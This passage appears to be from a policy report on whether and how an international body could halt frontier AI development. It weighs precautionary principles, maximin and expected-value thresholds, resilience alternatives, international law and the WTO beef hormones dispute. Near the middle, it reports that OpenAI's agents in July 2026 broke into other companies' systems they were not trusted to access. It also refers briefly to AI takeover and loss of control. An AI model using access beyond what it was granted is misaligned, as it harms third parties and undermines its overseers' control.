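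Postponing the hardest question is sensible when nobody can answer it yet, and the halt would produce evidence about how safety research fares under a cap. But postponement also strengthens the bargaining position of any country that wants to resume training, since it would only have to reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the fifth year to end. Finke suggests letting a subset of the members approve the conditions if unanimity looks unlikely. This would remove the single-country veto but bind some members to a judgement they had rejected.

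### What a requirement of consensus does

The effect of requiring scientific consensus depends on which decision the requirement applies to. Suppose a body with the power to halt AI counts 90% agreement among experts as consensus. In the 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Suppose, for simplicity, that these researchers consider advanced AI too dangerous to build and the other 62% do not.

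With the same experts holding the same opinions, the 62% can prevent a halt if the body needs a consensus on danger to start one, and the 38% can keep a halt in place if the body needs a consensus on safety to lift it. Just over 10% would be enough to block either decision. As long as the science is contested, the rule preserves whatever is already happening, so the important decision is whether to start with a halt in place.

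The *Statement on Superintelligence* starts with a ban, which people worried about AI can then stop from being lifted. Under the evidence dilemma, governments are tempted to wait for proof of danger, which lets those who are not worried block a halt. Buterin's scheme leaves AI running until a signature is missing. Restarting the machines then takes all three bodies, so any one of them can keep the machines off, whether out of fear or to obstruct. Finke's plan uses an agreement that expires, so the halt eventually ends if the parties keep disagreeing.

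A veto also gives people a reason to stay unconvinced. A company that needed a consensus on safety would pay for research that might produce one, and its opponents would pay for research that raised doubts. If the rule instead required a consensus on danger, the company would pay for the research that raised doubts, and its opponents would pay for research that might produce the consensus. A body that relied on counting experts would have to ask who funded them and whether they had seen the evidence themselves.

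The two rules also affect what researchers can learn. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too simple. Using them to study the risks of today's agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. If he is right, a halt that confines researchers to weak models may prevent them from gathering the evidence needed to end it. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, even above the compute limit. This would help, although large exceptions could recreate the danger the treaty is meant to prevent.

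Without a halt, researchers would learn more about powerful systems because companies would keep building them. They might find that the systems are safe, or discover too late that they are not. A fatal training run cannot be undone, while a needless halt can be lifted, although people who would have benefited from AI may die in the meantime. The case for giving the worried side the veto rests on this difference in reversibility, and the precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to specify how much that difference should matter.

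## What the precautionary principle permits

The precautionary principle is a family of principles that share the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to delay protection against serious harm. Past mistakes explain much of their appeal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos while its link to lung disease was unproven, and by the time the link was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Supporters of a halt to AI fear the same mistake on a larger scale. But versions of the principle differ greatly in what they would permit a halting body to do.

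### From Rio to a reversed burden of proof

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, when there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not put off cost-effective protection merely because they lack "full scientific certainty".

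Principle 15 removes scientific uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing, but a government may still decline to act because a measure costs too much or would not work. If the principle applied to AI, a government could not refuse a halt merely because Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about the danger, but it would not have to order one.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version of the principle at the Wingspread Conference in 1998. Their statement calls for precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. It also calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected. A body that met in secret to halt AI development would violate this version even if it was right about the danger.

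The UN General Assembly had gone further in 1982, declaring in its World Charter for Nature that nobody should go ahead with an activity until people fully understand the harm it might do. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue for a similar rule for AI in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They cite Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who argued in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests that the party causing a danger may hold most of the information about it. AI companies likewise hold most of the information about the dangers their systems may pose.

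Reversing the burden of proof does not settle how much proof is enough. Druzin and colleagues would keep AI products off the market until people fully understand their potential adverse effects. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so this standard would forbid nearly all of them, including models that millions of people have used for years. A workable rule would have to specify a test that a safe system could pass.

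### Harm, knowledge and remedy

Carter and Peterson explain in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* that versions of the principle that tell people what to do have three parts. A harm condition specifies how bad the possible damage must be, a knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence must be, and a remedy specifies what to do if both are met. One version for AI might require stopping the largest training runs for six months if a technology could cause human extinction and scientists have described a credible way for that to happen. Someone could accept that version but reject one that required a permanent stop.

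The knowledge condition is hard to write because evidence can point to a high or low probability of harm, and that probability can itself be well or poorly supported. Carter and Peterson imagine a regulator who knows for certain that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out a salmon species, and has weak grounds for believing that another has an 80% chance. It isn't obvious which activity the regulator should restrict first. Most estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are weakly supported, like the 80% figure, so a body deciding whether to halt AI needs to consider how well supported an estimate is as well as how high it is.

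They also ask whether regulators should accept weaker evidence when the stakes are higher. If regulators don't, catastrophes get no special treatment, which defeats much of the purpose of precaution. If they do, someone must decide whose view of the stakes counts. A construction company in Alaska, for example, may care much less about salmon than the environmental regulator does. Extinction mostly avoids this difficulty, since it would also kill the people building AI. But people would still disagree about how much harm a halt would do, because a patient whose disease AI might cure has more to lose from a two-year delay than a healthy twenty-year-old.

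The philosopher Daniel Steel adds two requirements to this three-part structure, according to a critical review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Steel's rule against paralysis tells decision-makers to avoid procedures that scientific uncertainty can stall. Steel thinks this excludes relying on cost-benefit analysis alone, because a regulator who must first show that a precaution's expected benefits exceed its costs may be unable to act without the numbers. A body with the power to halt AI would be stuck in the same way if it had to wait for expert consensus. Read literally, the rule also counts against a ban that nobody can lift until experts agree.

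Steel's other requirement is proportionality, which has two tests. A version of the principle must not recommend a precaution and also recommend against it (consistency), and it must prefer cheaper precautions (efficiency).

The consistency test matters because halting AI is risky too. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the consequences of error for governments considering a treaty against superintelligence: a wrong decision to continue ends in extinction, while a country that wrongly halts may lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and fall behind countries that ignore the treaty. Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that because AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity, a principle that forbids catastrophic risks forbids both building it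 and not building it.

Steel's consistency test provides one reply to this objection. If the harm condition is extinction, losing a few years of medical progress does not meet it, so the principle can recommend a halt without also forbidding one. But some side effects of a halt might meet the condition. A war to enforce the treaty could become nuclear, a halt that bound only careful developers could give the lead to a reckless one, and the body imposing the halt could become a danger. If the evidence for any of these is as good as the evidence for an AI takeover, supporters of the halt must narrow it or find better evidence. The objection is therefore strong against a global ban enforced by bombing, and much weaker against a three-month stop that the main AI powers have accepted.

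The efficiency test would require a body that orders a halt to explain why outside testing or a short waiting period would not be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that controls need to begin before training, because a dangerous system can do harm as soon as someone runs it. They add that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. The same could be true of a pause of ten or twenty years. Without some estimate of how much each further year would reduce the risk, the test does little to limit a halt.

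Steel also wants precautionary values to influence how scientists judge evidence, but the reviewer has a good objection. If cautious scientists write a report and cautious regulators then assess it using a cautious rule, the same possible harm counts two or three times. A halting body should ask its experts for their best estimates and apply caution only in its own decision, where outsiders can see how much it has added.

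### When nobody knows the probability

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A casino faces risk. John Maynard Keynes gave the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years as examples of uncertainty. The chance of extinction from AI is uncertain in the same sense.

*Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, a 2026 paper, discusses an argument for precaution when people don't know what the possible outcomes are. According to the paper, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the downside of the less familiar option if most surprises are unpleasant. That is a strong assumption, since many surprises in medicine have been pleasant.

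Maximin is the simplest rule for choosing under Knightian uncertainty. It selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so the decision-maker only has to rank the outcomes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates its main weakness with a choice between an option that yields either 7 or 6 and one that yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

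The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions. People must have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable, and have reason to think the threat realistic. Extinction is unacceptable, and reliable probabilities are missing. Experts disagree about whether the threat is realistic. The condition about gains fits AI worst, because many people care a great deal about curing disease and ending poverty. People accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits, so it is hard to see why a society should hold that no gain can outweigh even a small chance of extinction.

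In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) nevertheless considers AI a prime case for maximin. Tokson argues that regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until the costs and benefits are easier to measure. That may be good advice, but it doesn't follow from maximin.

An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, which the encyclopedia also describes, shows why. A lake is dying, and officials can treat it with iron acetate. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others that the lake will recover by itself, and others that it will die regardless. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the treatment's harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome of treatment is a dead lake and harmed animals, at −17, while the worst outcome of doing nothing is a dead lake, at −12. Under maximin, officials should therefore do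 nothing.

A halt to AI is like the iron acetate. Unless the halt makes catastrophe impossible, the worst outcome is that everyone dies anyway, after going without some of AI's benefits. Maximin therefore does not support a halt that only makes extinction less likely. Phillips-Robins makes a related point about pandemics, arguing that the rule cannot help officials choose between policies because no policy can eliminate the worst case.

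Another rule, minimax regret, picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how far an option falls short of the one that would have been best in hindsight. Officials who leave the lake alone risk a regret of 7, because treatment might have saved it at a cost of 5. If they treat it, they risk a regret of only 5, so under this rule they should treat it. The rule would also favour a halt that might prevent extinction, if halting would lose much less than extinction would. Minimax regret suits the AI debate better because it counts lost benefits, but officials can use it only if they can put numbers on how good or bad the outcomes are.

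The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends precaution against catastrophe without making maximin a general rule. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators should take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. Druzin and colleagues cite his earlier book, *Laws of Fear*, for the view that a large margin of safety makes sense when nobody can give the probability of a catastrophe. But Sunstein also wants regulators to choose the least costly means to achieve their aims.

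Sunstein has since stressed the limits of maximin. A society that spent whatever it took to remove each of twenty catastrophic risks of unknown probability might have nothing left to prevent a terrible event that was almost certain. Removing the worst case for AI would also mean losing extraordinary benefits, and could create new dangers that are just as uncertain. For Sunstein, maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up comparatively little. Whether that is true of a halt depends on how much would be given up and how much protection the halt would provide.

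### How likely the catastrophe must be

Phillips-Robins wants government agencies to use cost-benefit analysis even for the risk of extinction. Officials have to decide something, and any decision implies a view of the odds. People who doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of a terrorist attack on the New York subway still ride it, so they must think an attack very unlikely. A rule that ignores only implausible threats also requires a probability threshold. Without numbers, precaution can lead to absurd decisions, such as rejecting a heart drug that would save thousands of lives because of a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem.

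The argument is weakest in assuming that people who make a choice have good reasons for the odds it implies. Phillips-Robins acknowledges Jon Elster's example of a political scientist who could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on that number. A body deciding whether to halt AI can avoid some of this difficulty by asking how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a halt to be worthwhile, which is easier to answer than how likely a catastrophe is.

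Let p be the probability of catastrophe without a halt, L the number of lives it would cost, r the fraction by which the halt reduces that probability, and C the lives lost because the halt delays AI's benefits. Without a halt, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is (1 − r)pL + C. The halt saves lives on average when

p > C/(rL).

Suppose that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that a halt would reduce its probability by a tenth and cost 1 million lives. The threshold is then 1 million divided by 800 million, or 0.125%. These figures are illustrative, and the answer changes greatly with them:

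| Lives lost through delay (C) | Halt cuts risk by 50% | Halt cuts risk by 10% | Halt cuts risk by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.025% | 0.125% | 1.25% |
| 10 million | 0.25% | 1.25% | 12.5% |
| 100 million | 2.5% | 12.5% | Never worthwhile |

The figure of 1 million lives lost may be much too low. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 30 million deaths, and a one-year halt that cut the risk by a tenth would be worthwhile only if p were above 3.75%. A twenty-year halt would lead to 600 million deaths, so it would be worthwhile only if p were above 75% if it cut the risk by a tenth, or above 15% if it halved the risk. A halt that made catastrophe more likely, for instance by helping the least careful developer, would not be worthwhile at any p.

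Experts who disagree about p can still agree on a halt if their estimates all exceed the threshold for one. With a threshold of 0.125%, this is true of the median estimates in the 2022 forecasting exercise, which were 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. If the threshold rises to 1.25%, the median superforecaster would oppose the halt and the other two would still support it. At 12.5%, all three would oppose it, but the median guest at the 2026 summit on existential risk, with an estimate of 25%, would support it. LeCun would oppose it at all three thresholds.

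Agreement would be rarer than this suggests, because people who disagree about p usually disagree about r and C as well. Someone who sees AI as a controllable tool will probably expect it to do more good and doubt that a halt could prevent much harm, while someone who expects a takeover may think the benefits would never arrive. A body that orders a halt should therefore publish its estimates of all three, so that critics can see which one they dispute.

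Governments may also use a different threshold from the one that is best for humanity. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, and finds that pausing becomes a country's best response once the risk of catastrophe passes a certain level. That level depends partly on how far ahead the country is and how much the winner would gain. A government that counts losing the race as a harm could sensibly refuse a halt that would benefit the world. The paper sets the risk at 15% and calls this an evidence-based estimate. That description is generous, because experts' answers depend heavily on the wording of the question.

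The formula can also justify too much. If L includes everyone who might live in the future, it becomes so large that almost any p is enough for a halt. Phillips-Robins discusses this problem as fanaticism, where a tiny, poorly supported chance of an enormous loss outweighs a near-certain chance to save thousands of people. Part of the proposed solution is to trust an estimate less as the claimed stakes grow, and to require a convincing argument in words alongside the numbers. A very small p may also be too low, because the safety argument behind it may be wrong. If the case for a halt works only when trillions of future people are counted, it depends very little on the evidence about AI.

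### Waiting to learn

Sunstein's 2006 article also treats precaution as a way to delay a decision until more is known. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about how likely or large it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Similarly, an investor who buys a financial option pays a small sum now for the right to decide about a larger purchase once the price is clearer. A halt to AI could also leave the decision for later, since companies could still train the model then.

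An option is worth paying for only if something might change before the decision. If researchers learn nothing and nobody prepares during a one-year halt, the same training run takes place a year later with the same danger. The halt then has an r of zero, and people have lost a year's benefits for nothing. Suppose instead that any fatal flaw has a 50% chance of being found during the halt, and that if researchers find it there is a 20% chance that developers fix it or the halting body keeps the model from being built. The halt then reduces the risk by 10%, as in the first example. If the chance of finding the flaw is only 5%, r falls to 1% and the threshold is ten times as high. (These figures are illustrative too.)

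A body that halts AI development on disputed evidence should therefore have to gather more evidence. It would need to decide in advance what it hopes to learn, pay for the research, give independent scientists access to the companies' systems, and set a date for reviewing the results. International trade law attaches a similar duty to temporary food-safety restrictions. If Amodei is right that researchers learn little about strong models from studying weak ones, the body would also have to permit some closely supervised work on strong models. If a year passed without useful results or any prospect of them, it could not renew the halt on the ground that it was still learning.

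Opponents of regulation also argue that governments should learn more before acting. Druzin and colleagues quote the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thinks governments should postpone any regulation meant to prevent extinction from AI for this reason. But governments that wait can still regulate in time only if there is some warning of the danger. A halt may not preserve the option to build AI later, either, because even a halt that officials call temporary may be politically hard to end.

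### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both the restrictions and the calculations. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that probability estimates of AI catastrophe have no proper foundation. An insurer can estimate risk from past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules of the game, but someone forecasting an AI catastrophe has neither comparable past events nor a precise model.

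Tokson had replied to an earlier version of this argument that forecasters can estimate the probability of each step towards extinction separately and multiply the results. They could estimate the chance that AI outgrows human control by looking at existing misaligned systems, and the consequences by looking at species that humans have driven extinct. This helps people see where they disagree, but it doesn't make the answer precise. If each of three steps could have a probability from 10% to 90%, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also relies on a survey in which a majority of AI experts supposedly gave extinction or its equivalent at least a 10% chance. If this was the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only one of its four questions produced such a majority, of 51%.

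Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements effectively ruled this out. But companies keep building more powerful AI while researchers study the danger, whereas observing an asteroid does not bring it closer. The comparison supports more research, and someone who wants a temporary halt can accept that.

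Their objection about legitimacy is stronger. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a huge number of existing laws. That is true of the principle in its absolute form, but Narayanan and Kapoor have since put it more moderately in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but want stronger reasons for it, and stronger reasons still if the restrictions fall on people who are not directly responsible for the harm or if officials bypass the normal process of government. A global halt on disputed evidence would be precautionary and could easily meet both of those further conditions, so the body ordering it would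 need an unusually good public justification.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead propose resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it. Governments could set up early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers, strengthen the computer systems of hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would help against many dangers, whether or not AI ever escapes human control. Restrictions depend on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made models much cheaper to train could make them ineffective. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in May 2026 that openly available models were only months behind the best ones, which limits how much time restrictions can gain.

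This is a persuasive case against relying on restrictions to prevent misuse, the subject of the 2026 essay. It is weaker when applied to loss of control, because a society can recover from a cyberattack but not from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophic loss of control unlikely partly because an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems that no one had trusted them to access. The damage was small, but the episode makes it harder to assume that people will decide what AI systems can access.

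They also admit that some measures that promote resilience, such as releasing powerful models openly, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. But governments can adopt the measures that help in either case now, and under Steel's efficiency test a halting body should have to show that those measures are insufficient before it orders anything broader.

### A legal duty to act

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about that risk. They say precaution is now a general principle of international law that extends beyond the environment. They also rely on the right to life in human rights treaties, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. Private companies have no direct obligations under these treaties, but governments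 must regulate what companies do.

International bodies have given this argument some support. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held in 2011 that states must take precautions when evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The UN Human Rights Committee's 2019 commentary on the right to life covers "reasonably foreseeable threats" and endorses precaution on climate change and environmental damage. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the committee considered threats to life that rising seas might pose in ten to fifteen years, but did not find that Australia had violated the right to life.

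But the principle's legal status is disputed, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as general or customary law. Some scholars think it applies only to the environment, and others think it permits states to act without obliging them to. The International Court of Justice held in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach to their treaty did not reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues concede that the reversal they favour lacks sufficient international support.

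The human rights cases also differ from the AI case. Several concern a rubbish dump, a reservoir or a natural disaster, which nobody doubted could kill people, whereas scientists dispute whether the danger from AI exists at all. In cases about protecting particular individuals, the European Court of Human Rights has asked for a "real and immediate risk", which would be hard to prove for extinction from AI. A court could do what Druzin and colleagues want, but it would have to extend existing law.

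Even if the duty exists, it doesn't give a global body authority to halt anything. Human rights courts usually let states choose how to protect life, as long as they assess the danger and have a working system of rules and supervision. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form AI regulation should take. A government might fulfil the duty by licensing developers and requiring outside tests. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but they can then decide against one.

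States may also have a duty to cooperate. In 2001 the law of the sea tribunal told Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the risks of a British nuclear fuel plant and to work out ways of dealing with them. Sharing information with a neighbour demands much less of a state than obeying an international body's order to shut down data centres. Even where a state has a duty, that does not entitle just any outside party to enforce it.

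The legal argument is more useful to a government that wants to restrict AI than to a body that wants to force an unwilling government to act. If another country complained that the restrictions broke a trade agreement, the government could reply that international law lets it protect its people before the science is settled. European governments tried a similar defence in a long dispute over beef.

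## The beef hormones dispute at the World Trade Organization

Many North American farmers give cattle growth hormones to make them gain more weight from the same feed. In the 1980s the European Communities (EC), the trading bloc that became the European Union, banned the practice and stopped importing meat from treated cattle, fearing that hormone residues could cause cancer. An international expert committee thought the meat was safe. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which judges trade disputes between its member governments. The parties settled after two rounds of litigation. The judges had to decide what a government must show before it restricts something that most relevant experts consider safe.

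### The ban and the first complaint

The dispute concerned six hormones, three that occur naturally in cattle and people (oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone) and three that are synthetic (trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate, or MGA). According to the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), the European Communities (EC) began the ban with a directive of July 1981. The directive generally prohibited giving hormones to farm animals, but member states could allow five of the six for fattening until the EC had examined their effects. The EC ended that exception in 1988 and kept the ban in place with a 1996 directive. The same rule applied to European and foreign farmers.

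The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect on 1 January 1995. It gave new legal weight to the international food standards set by the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an intergovernmental body. That July, Codex voted 33 to 29, with seven abstentions, to adopt standards under which five of the hormones (all but MGA) were acceptable in beef. It relied on a finding by JECFA, an expert committee of two United Nations agencies, that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly.

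That close vote is poor evidence that scientists were evenly split. The delegates who vote at Codex represent governments, while JECFA's scientists reach their conclusions by consensus. The vote mostly showed that governments disagreed about whether to accept the committee's advice. A close vote among governments on halting AI would be similarly poor evidence of what scientists think.

The United States and Canada each complained about the ban. The same three panellists heard both cases and published two reports on 18 August 1997, including the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1997). They found that the EC had not based its ban on a risk assessment and had departed from international standards without justification. They also found that the EC was arbitrarily stricter about hormones than about comparable risks, which amounted to a disguised restriction on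 trade. The EC appealed against all three findings.

### The rules on evidence

Four provisions of the food safety agreement set out what evidence a government needs:

- Article 2.2: a government may restrict trade only as far as it needs to in order to protect life or health. It must act on scientific principles, and it may not maintain a restriction "without sufficient scientific evidence", except as Article 5.7 allows.
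- Article 3.3: a government may protect its people more strictly than an international standard would, if it has a scientific justification or follows the agreement's rules on assessing risk.
- Article 5.1: a government must base its restriction on a risk assessment that is appropriate to the circumstances.
- Article 5.7: when the scientific evidence is insufficient, a government may adopt a provisional measure, but it must then look for better evidence and review the measure.

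The EC argued that Article 3.3 allowed stricter protection on either of two grounds, and that the first, scientific justification, did not require a risk assessment. The Appellate Body, the WTO's court of appeal, admitted that the article was "not a model of clarity" but concluded that both grounds required one (paragraphs 175 to 177 of the 1998 WTO report).

Each government decides how much risk its people should bear, and no tribunal may overrule that choice. Norway, a third party in the appeal, gave the example of one country that tolerates almost no deaths from a substance and another that accepts one death per million people each year. But the claim that the substance poses a risk at all is factual, and a tribunal may review the evidence for it. A body deciding whether to halt AI would need a similar distinction between facts and values.

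The agreement defines a risk assessment as an evaluation of the "potential" for harm. The panel had treated this as meaning probability, but the Appellate Body objected that "potential" means only that something is possible (paragraph 184). A government does not have to show that a risk exceeds any minimum size, or even put a number on it (paragraph 186). But it does need more than the theoretical doubt that always remains because science can never prove a substance completely safe.

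A risk can also count even if scientists cannot measure it in a laboratory. The judges wanted assessments to cover risks in the world "where people live and work and die" (paragraph 187), including the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones and inspectors would fail to notice. A government may also rely on an assessment by another country or an international organisation (paragraph 190). Under a similar rule for AI, a body with the power to halt development could count misuse and failures of oversight as risks, and it could rely on someone else's scientific review.

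### Why the EC lost in 1998

The Appellate Body issued its report on 16 January 1998. The EC won many of the legal arguments and still lost the case.

One of those wins concerned the burden of proof, which the panel had placed on the EC, partly because the ban was stricter than the Codex standards. The Appellate Body reversed this (paragraphs 97 to 109), holding that a complaining country must make a prima facie case, meaning one strong enough to succeed if unanswered, before the defending country has to respond. This changed nothing in practice, because the EC had no risk assessment that supported its ban, so the judges were satisfied that the United States and Canada had made such a case.

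The EC also argued that precaution had become a rule of customary international law, so a government need not wait for scientists around the world to agree. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" rather than a principle. The Appellate Body said it was "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to take a position on this abstract question (paragraph 123). It ruled that, whatever the principle's status, governments had not written it into the agreement as an excuse for breaking the other rules, so it could not override Article 5.1 (paragraphs 124 and 125).

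Precaution still had some influence on how a panel should judge evidence. The agreement reflects it in Article 5.7, in the preamble and in the right to choose stricter protection. A panel deciding whether a government has enough evidence should remember that "responsible, representative governments commonly act from perspectives of prudence and precaution" when people might suffer irreversible harm such as death (paragraph 124). A panel should therefore be sympathetic to a cautious government, but this guidance doesn't specify how much less evidence to accept.

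The Appellate Body required a "rational relationship" between the restriction and the risk assessment (paragraph 193), meaning that the assessment must reasonably support the restriction. The panel had wanted the scientific conclusions behind the ban to match those of the studies. The Appellate Body thought that comparing them was useful but that a match was not essential.

It also ruled that a government need not follow the majority of scientists (paragraph 194). A risk assessment can present both mainstream and dissenting views, and a responsible government may act in good faith on a divergent opinion from "qualified and respected sources". The judges thought this especially reasonable when a risk threatens life and people perceive it as a "clear and imminent threat" to public health. Supporters of a halt to AI can use most of this passage, though the word "imminent" would cause the same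 trouble as it does in Anthropic's draft bill.

So the EC could rely on a minority of scientists, but hardly any of them had studied the effects of eating the hormone residues left in beef from treated cattle. The studies that dealt specifically with hormones as growth promoters had concluded that this use was safe, usually on the condition that farmers followed good practice. The EC relied heavily on monographs by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which showed that hormones in general could cause cancer but did not examine the residues in beef. The Appellate Body considered the monographs relevant but not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand" (paragraph 200).

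The EC did have one expert who addressed the right question. At a meeting in February 1997, George Lucier, a scientist advising the panel, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women then alive in Europe and North America would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases would be related to oestrogens from outside the body, and one would come from eating beef from cattle given oestrogen as prescribed. The judges calculated in a footnote that, if Lucier was right, up to 371 people could get cancer in a European Union of 371 million. (The estimate was for women, so about half that number would have been closer.)

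The panel had dismissed Lucier's estimate as a statistical range of zero to one in a million, but the Appellate Body rejected it because he had not based it on his own research into hormone residues in beef. It therefore could not outweigh the studies that had examined those residues specifically (paragraph 198). An expert's unsupported estimate of one in a thousand might have failed for the same reason. The small size of the risk did not decide the matter because the agreement requires no minimum, so a properly researched estimate of one in a million might have supported a ban.

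The argument about misuse failed for a similar reason. The studies that found treated beef safe had assumed correct use, but a farmer might inject too much of a hormone or put an implant in the wrong place. The judges agreed that the EC could consider such dangers. But it had submitted only one study that discussed them systematically, and that study set out a theoretical framework without investigating what farmers and border inspectors did. This was at best "the beginning of an assessment" (paragraph 207). Much of the writing on how AI could escape human control is at about the same stage.

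MGA was a harder case because no international standard existed for it and the EC had almost no evidence about it. The United States and Canada said they had assessed the hormone before approving it, but refused to hand over the assessments because the material was confidential and belonged to companies. The EC complained that the panel had condoned the refusal. The Appellate Body noted the "almost complete absence of evidence" and still ruled against the EC (paragraph 201). This precedent is alarming for AI because, under the same rule, companies could help to defeat a restriction by keeping the evidence about their own systems secret. A body that orders halts would need either the power to obtain that evidence or permission to assume the worst about anything a company withheld.

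The Appellate Body did clear the EC of bad faith, reversing the panel's finding that the ban was a disguised trade restriction (paragraphs 245 and 246). The panel had suspected that the ban was meant to protect European farmers, because Europe had a surplus of beef and allowed unlimited residues of two growth-promoting drugs used in pigs. But European farmers could not use the hormones either, and the record showed deep public anxiety about cancer and about a black market in veterinary drugs. A government can be sincerely worried about a danger and still lack the evidence to act on it. Similarly, even if somebody refuted the charges of "regulatory capture" and "Cold War tactics" in the AI debate, the case for a halt would still need evidence.

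### Sanctions, new studies and a new ban

The WTO's members adopted the ruling on 13 February 1998, and an arbitrator gave the EC fifteen months to comply. The EC used the time to begin gathering the evidence it had lacked. The European Commission started 17 studies of the hormones, according to the WTO's *United States* (2008), the Appellate Body's report on the second round of the dispute. In April 1999 the EC's scientific committee concluded from the evidence so far that oestradiol could both start tumours and make them grow. It could not estimate the size of the risk for any of the six hormones, and it was most worried about children before puberty. On 12 May, a day before the deadline, the EC announced that it was not in a position to lift the ban.

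The WTO cannot force a government to change its laws, but it can allow the countries that won a case to retaliate. Arbitrators calculated that the ban was costing the United States $116.8 million and Canada C$11.3 million a year in trade. At the end of July the United States imposed duties of 100% on a range of European imports, and Canada followed on 1 August. The EC kept its ban even though the duties hurt its exporters.

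The scientific committee reviewed its opinion in 2000 and again in 2002, after all 17 studies were complete, and did not change its conclusions. In September 2003 the EC adopted a new directive that permanently banned oestradiol in meat production, on the ground that the committee now considered it a cause of cancer. The directive also banned the other five hormones provisionally while the EC looked for more complete information. The EC then said it had complied with the ruling and that the sanctions should end. The United States and Canada disagreed, and in November 2004 the EC began its own case.

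### When evidence is insufficient

The provisional ban relied on Article 5.7, which the EC had expressly declined to use in the first round. The Appellate Body has read four conditions into the article (paragraph 676 of the 2008 WTO report):

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government adopts the measure on the basis of the pertinent information that is available.
3. The government seeks the additional information it needs for a more objective assessment of the risk.
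4. The government reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The first two apply when a government adopts a measure, and the others for as long as it keeps the measure in place.

"Insufficient" has a narrower meaning in Article 5.7 than in ordinary speech. In a 2003 dispute over Japan's restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient only when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether quantitative or qualitative, and that scientific uncertainty does not trigger the article. Japan could not use the article because scientists had long studied the apple disease in question.

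The 2008 report applies the same idea to controversy among experts (paragraph 677). If scientists have plenty of evidence but disagree about what it means, a government can still assess the risk, and it may follow a respectable minority of them. Article 5.1 then applies, and a provisional measure is unavailable. The evidence becomes insufficient when gaps in it prevent a sufficiently objective conclusion. A respected scientist can reveal such a gap by showing that existing studies do not support the conclusions others have drawn.

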